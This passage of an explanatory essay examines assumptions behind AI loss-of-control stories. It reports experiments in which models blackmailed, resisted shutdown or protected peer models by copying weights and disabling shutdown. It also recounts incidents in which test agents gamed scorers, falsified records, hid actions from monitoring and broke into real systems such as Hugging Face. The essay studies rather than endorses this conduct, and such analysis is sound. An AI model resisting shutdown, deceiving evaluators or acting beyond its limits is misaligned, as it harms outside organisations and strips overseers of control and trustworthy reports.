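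Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic partly agree. They think Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. Anthropic has since tried to change this tendency through training. The researchers tested their explanation with a scenario in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had another name than when it was called Claude, but it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

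If the model was playing a part, the experiment is weaker evidence of a lasting desire for survival. This is less reassuring about what an agent will do. An agent playing a blackmailer with access to a real mailbox would send a real threat, which would harm the executive who received it whether or not the agent was role-playing. The objection would be reassuring only if models took up such parts in fiction and never in real work, which depends partly on whether they can tell the two apart.

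### Whether models recognise a test

Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the challenge. They used a second copy of Gemini to classify what the model wrote just after the warning, and people checked a sample of the classifications. The tested model raised this possibility in 33 per cent of non-compliant runs when it had received no instruction about shutdown, and in 89 per cent when it had received one. Because far fewer runs were non-compliant with the instruction, these percentages correspond to about 31 and 14 per cent of all runs, respectively.

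In the discussion, one author compares the set-up to an escape room. A player spots the key to the next door, and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. Many players would assume the real challenge was to get the key without ending the game. The maths problems were trivial and the warning was sudden and dramatic, so a model might reasonably draw the same conclusion. In that case, suspecting a test would make it *more* likely to resist.

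By contrast, in research at two Californian universities that Kahn describes, some models appeared to do their work honestly when they thought people were monitoring them and misbehaved when they thought nobody was. A model's suspicion that it is being tested may raise the rate of bad behaviour in a test that looks like a game and lower it in one that looks like an inspection, so researchers cannot correct for it by a fixed amount.

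Summerfield and colleagues object to the usual term for this, "evaluation awareness". Models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations better than chance, but an image classifier can likewise tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Their objection to the word seems fair, but a test can still mislead people if a model with no awareness at all responds differently to text that has the features of a test.

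### Protecting another model

The experiments at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested the first assumption more directly. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) set out to study goals that nobody had given the models. As Kahn describes the set-up, a model working for a fictional company had to evaluate another model or manage the server that held that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. The prompt did not ask the model to prevent this, and Dawn Song, who led the research, said the prompt did not stress the importance of any goal.

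All the models showed some tendency to protect a peer model. They inflated its scores, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when its records showed that the two had worked well together. Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. It also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when a peer was present, in 31 per cent of trials compared with 1 per cent without one. The models protected even peers that had been uncooperative, though less strongly.

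Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do the work, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal might inconvenience an employer, but it leaves people in charge because they can overrule it or give the job to somebody else. Counting such refusals together with secret copying would exaggerate the danger.

Song told Kahn that her team does not know why the models did this. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. The team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the weights when it ran in software that companies use to build agents. This setup was more realistic, although the company and the threat were still invented. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on a small open model, found the tendency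 almost equally strong at three successive stages of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, though the kind of misbehaviour changed from stage to stage.

### Scores of zero

Models now do much better on the original blackmail test. *Why Anthropic’s Claude AI tried to “blackmail” engineers?* (Divya, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its models have had perfect or near-perfect scores since Claude Haiku 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 on their current set of tests, but say this does not guarantee safety in other situations.

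Independent researchers Cooper and Velásquez obtained similar results when they recreated the blackmail scenario and another in which the model could leak confidential files to a competitor. They ran each scenario three times with each of two prompt styles, on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. None of the 48 runs ended in a harmful action. Every model clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, some answers reached the length limit before the model had formally declined, but the reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail.

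Each model faced the blackmail scenario only six times. A model that blackmailed people in three runs out of ten would get through six runs without doing so about 12 per cent of the time (0.7<sup>6</sup>). More runs would reveal behaviour that common, but something that happens once in 10,000 runs would still have about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000, and a popular agent may carry out far more than 10,000 tasks.

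Repeating a scenario, however many times, cannot show how a model would behave in a different one. Cooper and Velásquez suspect that their models refused because the plots had been public for so long that developers' training now covers them. There is direct evidence of something similar for one model. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas with much the same structure as the test. A model trained this way may have learned to behave well in general or only in scenarios like the test, and its test results cannot distinguish between the two.

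Sonnet 4.5 seems to have learned something closer to how to pass the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from those in its training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on near-copies of the test. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of training lowered the rate on the test without improving behaviour on broader measures not used in training. They consider it risky because it makes a fault harder to detect while leaving most of it in place.

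Opus 4.5 also has a mixed record. It scored zero on Anthropic's tests, yet Potter and colleagues list it among the models that tried to preserve themselves or their peers. These findings are compatible because a model can learn that blackmail is wrong without learning to grade another model honestly when a bad grade would get that model deleted. Cooper and Velásquez want future tests to use harder, less public scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues concede that their auditing cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

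## What AI agents did outside their limits in 2026

The blackmail and shutdown experiments used invented companies and executives. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations or people. These cases are relevant to three of the seven assumptions: that the machine has an aim its operators don't share, that people nearby see the danger in time, and that there is only one machine.

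### The test that OpenAI set

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from the internet. It switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do.

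Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Two independent groups that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how agents with impossible tasks began looking for other ways to get a passing score.

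OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal service that all the agents used to fetch software. Other agents found the request and answered it. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

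Within hours the agents had worked out the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have passed at once.

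### From cheating to an attack

Once some agents had reached the internet, they looked for material about the test on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They broke into its systems on 11 July, and about 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 already established on the message board. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems in under 13 hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which recovered about 17,600 separate actions.

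The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to find out how the scoring program worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. They used an AI system to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. The researchers had no time to check these tags carefully. They also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped something useful would turn up.

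On either account, OpenAI wanted to measure a skill, while the agents pursued a passing score. The experiment where a system turned over a toy brick instead of stacking it showed the same gap, but the results here were much worse. OpenAI traced the habit partly to training. It found cases in which the research model had earned reward by getting round an obstacle in an unintended way, and such probing became more common during one training run. The first assumption therefore holds in its modest form. None of the evidence suggests that the agents had a long-term plan against OpenAI or anyone else.

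Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, so ignorance of the limits does not explain the attack. One of them added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would manipulate a real person, even though the agents would have sent the email from a computer they had already hacked. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, and none of them did it.

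The agents also treated their own survival differently from HAL. Several ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances or end their runs, so that the others could learn from the results. One that thought it had little left to gain wrote "Sacrifice rational." This can still fit the argument about instrumental goals, because these agents thought their own runs could now do almost nothing to further their aim.

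### Who noticed, and how it ended

OpenAI had several chances to foresee what happened. Agents in earlier training runs had been leaving one another notes since 12 May, when one of them asked for a file it could not get. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using the notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service that carried their messages. OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to the service, took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how important the agents' message board was, and by 8 July agents had started a new one.

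Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), credits an AI system that sorts through security alerts. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, but when it announced the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible.

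The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm about agents inside OpenAI's systems led to an investigation that found stolen Hugging Face credentials. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face, which had been separately investigating the same incident, had already done so.

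Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board went silent at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. OpenAI halted the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

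The third assumption fit these events poorly, because the people closest to the agents saw warning signs for two months and misjudged them, and the victim raised the alarm. The sixth fit no better. The alarm on 19 July concerned agents running on a different internal model. They had found material the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stories in which a crew disconnects a ship's computer don't usually include this risk.

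This account has gaps. OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report, though they say that any removal important to their conclusions was noted. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small trials of a way to fool the scorer. The investigators found very little sign of agents trying to deceive humans, but they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were often millions of words or word fragments long. The same model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

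### Three breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest of the six took place in April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the access.

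In each case, the agent was taking part in an exercise against a fictional company and had been told that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise had left the connection open, so the agents did not have to break out to reach real systems. When they came across such systems, they mostly took them for part of the exercise.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that the game was real:

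- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in all four it carried on. It gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
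- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Mythos 5 wrongly treated the real world as a test, but its actions still affected the people whose systems it reached. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

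### A false identity in a British test

AISI began its own test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It deliberately gave agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safeguards. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI ran seven models in a total of 122 runs and counted 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions.

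In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to trick a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, whereas the agents at OpenAI had mostly tried to fool a scoring program. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, the agent pressured human reviewers, changed earlier records after someone questioned its actions, and considered continuing under another identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

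AISI detected the activity on 28 July from unusual data transfers and contained it within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. The institute accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. But OpenAI said that its model's two actions used the internet in ways the test's instructions prohibited. Both statements could be true if the instructions differed between tests.

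### The incidents beside the starship scenario

| Case | One machine or many | Aim | Delay before people knew | Who defended the system | Whether people could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship scenario | One | Its own, against the crew's | Short enough to act | The commander | Yes, after removing the commander |
| Hugging Face | About 1,200 agents in contact, on two models | A passing score | Hugging Face knew within about two days of the break-in, OpenAI after nine | Nobody known, though OpenAI let the tests continue in June and restarted them in July | Yes, though many agents stopped for unknown reasons |
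| Anthropic | Six runs, on three models | The flag in an exercise | From April to late July for the earliest | Nobody known | Yes; one agent stopped itself |
| AISI | Ten runs, mostly on one model | Solving a security challenge | Up to three days | Nobody known | Yes, within about an hour of detection |

The delays came from people not knowing that there was something to switch off. In June, OpenAI's staff let the tests go on because they thought the problem was minor. Nobody in these cases acted like the commander who refuses to switch the machine off, and nobody had to fight for the off switch.

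The share of runs that went wrong varied widely. It was about one in 12 at AISI and one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review, while at OpenAI nearly every agent established on the message board joined the attack. The circumstances differed too. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet, most of Anthropic's runs probably never reached it, and OpenAI's agents could follow one another's example. A figure for how often agents break their limits means little without a description of the circumstances.

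### Careless operators or an early warning

Some people read these events as ordinary security failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, the remedy is better sandboxes, faster alarms and clearer instructions. OpenAI's testing offers some support for this view. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

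Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved. That is hard to square with the idea that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, a possibility that Pinsent Masons says some commentators have raised.

Others see an early warning about the agents themselves. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. AISI called its case the "first time we have seen risks around autonomy and deception manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting. The best evidence for this reading is that OpenAI repaired its defences in early July and the agents got through them again within days. Poor security explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them kept going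 after many had recorded that they shouldn't be there.

The two readings are compatible, because losing control took both an opportunity, which careless operators provided, and agents with a tendency to use it. People who stress security are right that the setting was unusual. The agents were assigned to hack with safeguards off, and at OpenAI they were given tasks that could not be done honestly. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about an agent that books travel or settles insurance claims. They are much better evidence about what persistent agents will do when an assigned task is blocked and a forbidden route is open, which can happen in any line of work.

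None of the cases was loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, since people had a clear path to regaining control and did regain it. On the scale from deviation to strict loss of control, they belong near the deviation end. They would probably meet the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition, because the agents at OpenAI broke explicit instructions.

People regained control in every known incident, but that is limited reassurance, because there may be others that nobody has discovered. Anthropic found its own only after something went wrong at another company and gave it a reason to look.

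## Who can order a halt, and whether removing a leader achieves it

In the incidents of summer 2026, the people who wanted to stop the agents already had the authority to do so. In the starship scenario, the crew lacks that authority. The scenario's fourth, fifth and sixth assumptions are that one commander's authority keeps the machine running, that removing the commander restores the crew's ability to switch it off, and that no rival is running another machine elsewhere. Navies have rules for removing a captain, and the board of one AI company has tried removing its chief executive.

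### What naval law allows

A captain normally loses command by a superior's decision. *USS Mason Commander Relieved* (2026) reports a recent example, in which a rear admiral relieved Captain Chavius Lewis of command of a US destroyer on 13 February. The Navy gave its standard explanation, a "loss of confidence" in his ability to command.

A subordinate has to justify relieving a captain in far more detail. Article 1088 of *United States Navy Regulations Chapter 10* allows it in "most unusual and extraordinary circumstances" that might make it necessary, either by arresting the captain or by placing him on the sick list. Both methods appear in "The Doomsday Machine", where McCoy offers to certify Commodore Decker unfit and Spock threatens to arrest him. Starfleet has its own rules, but the Navy's conditions are a useful test of what Spock did.

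| Condition in article 1088 | Spock's position when he relieves Decker |
|---|---|
| Asking a higher authority first is impracticable | Probably met, because interference blocks messages to Starfleet |
| The subordinate is next in succession | Met, because Spock was in command until Decker took over |
| Keeping the commander would obviously do serious and irretrievable harm to the public interest | Met while the weapon is pulling the ship in, but doubtful once Decker breaks off the attack |
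| The subordinate is certain that no unknown instructions explain the commander's actions | Apparently met, because Decker has been alone on a wreck |
| The subordinate has investigated as fully as is practicable and thought carefully | Partly met, because Spock knows the weapon's hull is impenetrable but has only minutes |
| A reasonable, prudent and experienced officer would see removal as necessary | Probably met during the attack |
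| The decision rests on substantial evidence and the views of others able to judge | Partly met, because McCoy agrees but has not examined Decker |

The subordinate must also report everything to higher authority afterwards, and anyone who advised the removal shares responsibility for it. Spock's case for removing Decker is strongest while the weapon has hold of the ship, but he uses it only to make Decker retreat. When Spock takes command, on Kirk's order, the immediate danger has eased and his case is weaker.

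The condition about unknown instructions would be hard to meet in several of the other stories. Bowman and Poole did not know that officials had told HAL to keep a secret, and the captain of the Axiom did not know about AUTO's order. An officer who sees only how a machine behaves can think it is malfunctioning when it is following orders from a distant superior.

Article 1088 determines who commands the ship and is based on the assumption that the ship will follow its lawful captain's orders. Kirk was the lawful captain when he ordered the M-5 disengaged, but the order had no effect.

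### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that governed OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would temporarily replace him. The board's stated reason, as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

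The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but quickly lost the support it needed to make the decision last. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Murati campaigned for both men to return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. Search Engine Journal reported that a majority of OpenAI's employees wanted the board to resign. On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their seats.

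A committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the decision arose from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

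WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that his removal was not warranted. That goes further than the summary, since a board can be free to dismiss someone without being obliged to.

### What witnesses said later

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company and Altman, and several of the people involved testified under oath. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist says he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He then sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a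 leak, and did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with several of the people they concerned, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. Even if every accusation was true, the removal would have failed the procedural standard in article 1088, which calls for exhaustive investigation and the views of others.

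Testimony at the 2026 trial complicates the finding that safety was not the cause of Altman's dismissal. Toner said the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Murati said Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

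Altman denied being dishonest. On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to side with him and OpenAI, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports. Musk had claimed that Altman and Brockman betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman in 2023.

The testimony can be reconciled with WilmerHale's finding. Nobody has produced evidence that the directors removed Altman to stop a particular dangerous model, but they doubted whether they could rely on what he told them, including some of what he said about safety reviews. A board that cannot trust its information about safety has a reason to act before it knows of any specific danger, although that reason is much harder to explain to employees in a single paragraph.

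### How far the parallel holds

OpenAI's directors were Altman's lawful superiors, so they were more like the admiral who relieved Captain Lewis than a mutinous crew. OpenAI's employees sided with Altman. No machine was out of control, and the board did not order anyone to stop training a model, so the case is only indirect evidence about whether removing a leader restores the ability to shut down an AI.

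The episode is better evidence about who keeps AI work going. If the board had held firm, Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them could have continued at Microsoft. Sutskever also described a proposal, made that weekend, for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic and for Anthropic to take over its leadership. He opposed it, and practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. Either way, development would have continued under a different leader. This fits poorly with the fourth assumption, that one commander's authority keeps the machine running, because the work depended on researchers, money and computers that could move to another organisation.

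According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think they existed in November 2023. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he later signed the letter calling for Altman's return, to try to save the company. A director who wanted to halt dangerous work would face the same threat, and could resist it only if willing to lose the company.

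### Who can stop AI work now

A chief executive can stop a training run or a release, and a board can replace a chief executive who refuses. Employees have less direct means. They can refuse to do the work, resign or protest, as in the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026. A letter has no legal force, and its effect depends on how much the company needs the people who support it. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had enough influence to bring a leader back, and they might have been able to stop a project if as many of them had agreed on that.

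Someone who sees a danger may also need protection from dismissal. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has forbidden developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, such risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The protection applies to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify.

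SB 53 helps a warning reach a manager or the authorities, but it gives neither the employee nor the state attorney general the power to order a halt. Under article 1088, by contrast, the subordinate takes command, which is much more dangerous if the subordinate is wrong.

Governments could order a halt, but their present powers are limited. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to have a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, but that alone would not stop a company from training or using the model elsewhere. In the United States, Anthropic and several competitors signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has called for stronger measures, including a rule to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

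### The halts of 2026

Leaders of AI companies halted some of their own work several times in 2026 without anyone having to remove them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the attack on Hugging Face. The two-week pause covered training intended to prepare its latest models for release, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

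In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October.

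A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart.

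On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is probably the clearest case of staff concerns leading to a halt. But halting a release keeps a model from customers while leaving it on the company's computers, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a model OpenAI had never released.

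Anthropic's position changed twice during the year. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But several closely matched companies could all follow this policy, and none would ever stop.

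In September, Amodei proposed a way round this in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the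 release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it has also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones and has paused the general release of new advanced models. Its existing models remain available.

Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier in the largest offering on record, so the delay was some evidence that it was willing to bear a cost. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic alone would judge whether the condition for stopping had been met.

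These cases count against the fourth assumption for a different reason than Altman's dismissal does. The commanders used their own authority to slow the work, without a mutiny forcing them to. The sixth assumption, that no rival runs another machine, was false throughout. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models two months before Anthropic announced its delay.

### The crew's decision in numbers

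Whether a crew should remove its commander depends on how likely the danger is and how much removal would achieve. Suppose that removal does 10 units of harm, a disaster does 100, and removal has an 80 per cent chance of averting a disaster. If the probability of danger is p, removal prevents an average of p × 0.8 × 100, or 80p, units of harm. That exceeds the 10 units it causes once p is greater than 12.5 per cent, so a crew could be right to act even if it thought the machine was probably safe.

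If rivals run the same system, so that stopping one copy brings only a quarter of the benefit, removal prevents an average loss of 20p and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The crew's own machine is no safer, but removing the commander now reduces the danger much less.

A removed leader may also return, as Altman did. If half of all removals fail this way, the probability of averting the disaster falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

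| | No rivals | Rivals leave a quarter of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Removal lasts | Worthwhile above 12.5% | Worthwhile above 50% |
| Half of removals are reversed | Worthwhile above 25% | Never worthwhile; breaks even at 100% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the fifth and sixth assumptions matter so much to the plot. A crew can justify acting on a modest suspicion if it faces a single machine and has a switch that works as soon as the captain is gone. Without those advantages, it may not be justified in acting even if it is nearly certain.

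The example also assumes that the crew loses no more from a mistaken removal than from a justified one. But if the machine is harmless, the crew loses a good commander and perhaps a useful machine as well. If this raises the loss from a mistaken removal to 30, while the loss from a justified one stays at 10, the threshold without rivals rises from 12.5 to 30 per cent.

A temporary halt may be better than removal when the crew is unsure. Suppose a delay does 2 units of harm and has a 0.4 probability of averting the disaster. It becomes worthwhile once the danger exceeds 5 per cent. With the original figures for removal, delay remains the better choice until the danger reaches 20 per cent, where both options have a net benefit of 6. The crew might also learn something during the delay that changes its estimate. This is the best argument for the short pauses of 2026, provided the companies used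 the time to look for problems.

### Mistaken mutinies and obedient machines

The risk of a needless mutiny also grows with the number of officers who can act alone. Suppose the commander is right and the machine is safe, but each of ten officers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. If any one of them can act alone, and their errors are independent, the probability of a needless mutiny is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Article 1088 reduces the risk by allowing only the next officer in line to act and requiring that officer to consult others. The mutineers in *Battlestar Galactica* met neither condition, and their fear of the allied Cylons proved mistaken, at least during the revolt.

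The opposite danger is a leader whom nobody can remove. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their jobs would need far fewer of them. Davidson and colleagues worry most about three developments: AI systems loyal to an institution's leader instead of to the institution, secret loyalties built into systems during development, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

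Even a perfectly obedient computer could pose this threat, because the danger comes from the person giving the orders. In some ways, that would leave the starship's crew worse off than in the original scenario. Kirk's officers could refuse to serve under a tyrant, and the ship would hardly move without them. But if the M-5 worked as advertised and obeyed only the captain, he could lock them in their quarters and run the ship without them. Similarly, OpenAI's employees had influence over the board in 2023 because the company needed them. They would have much less influence over a leader whose AI systems could do the research.

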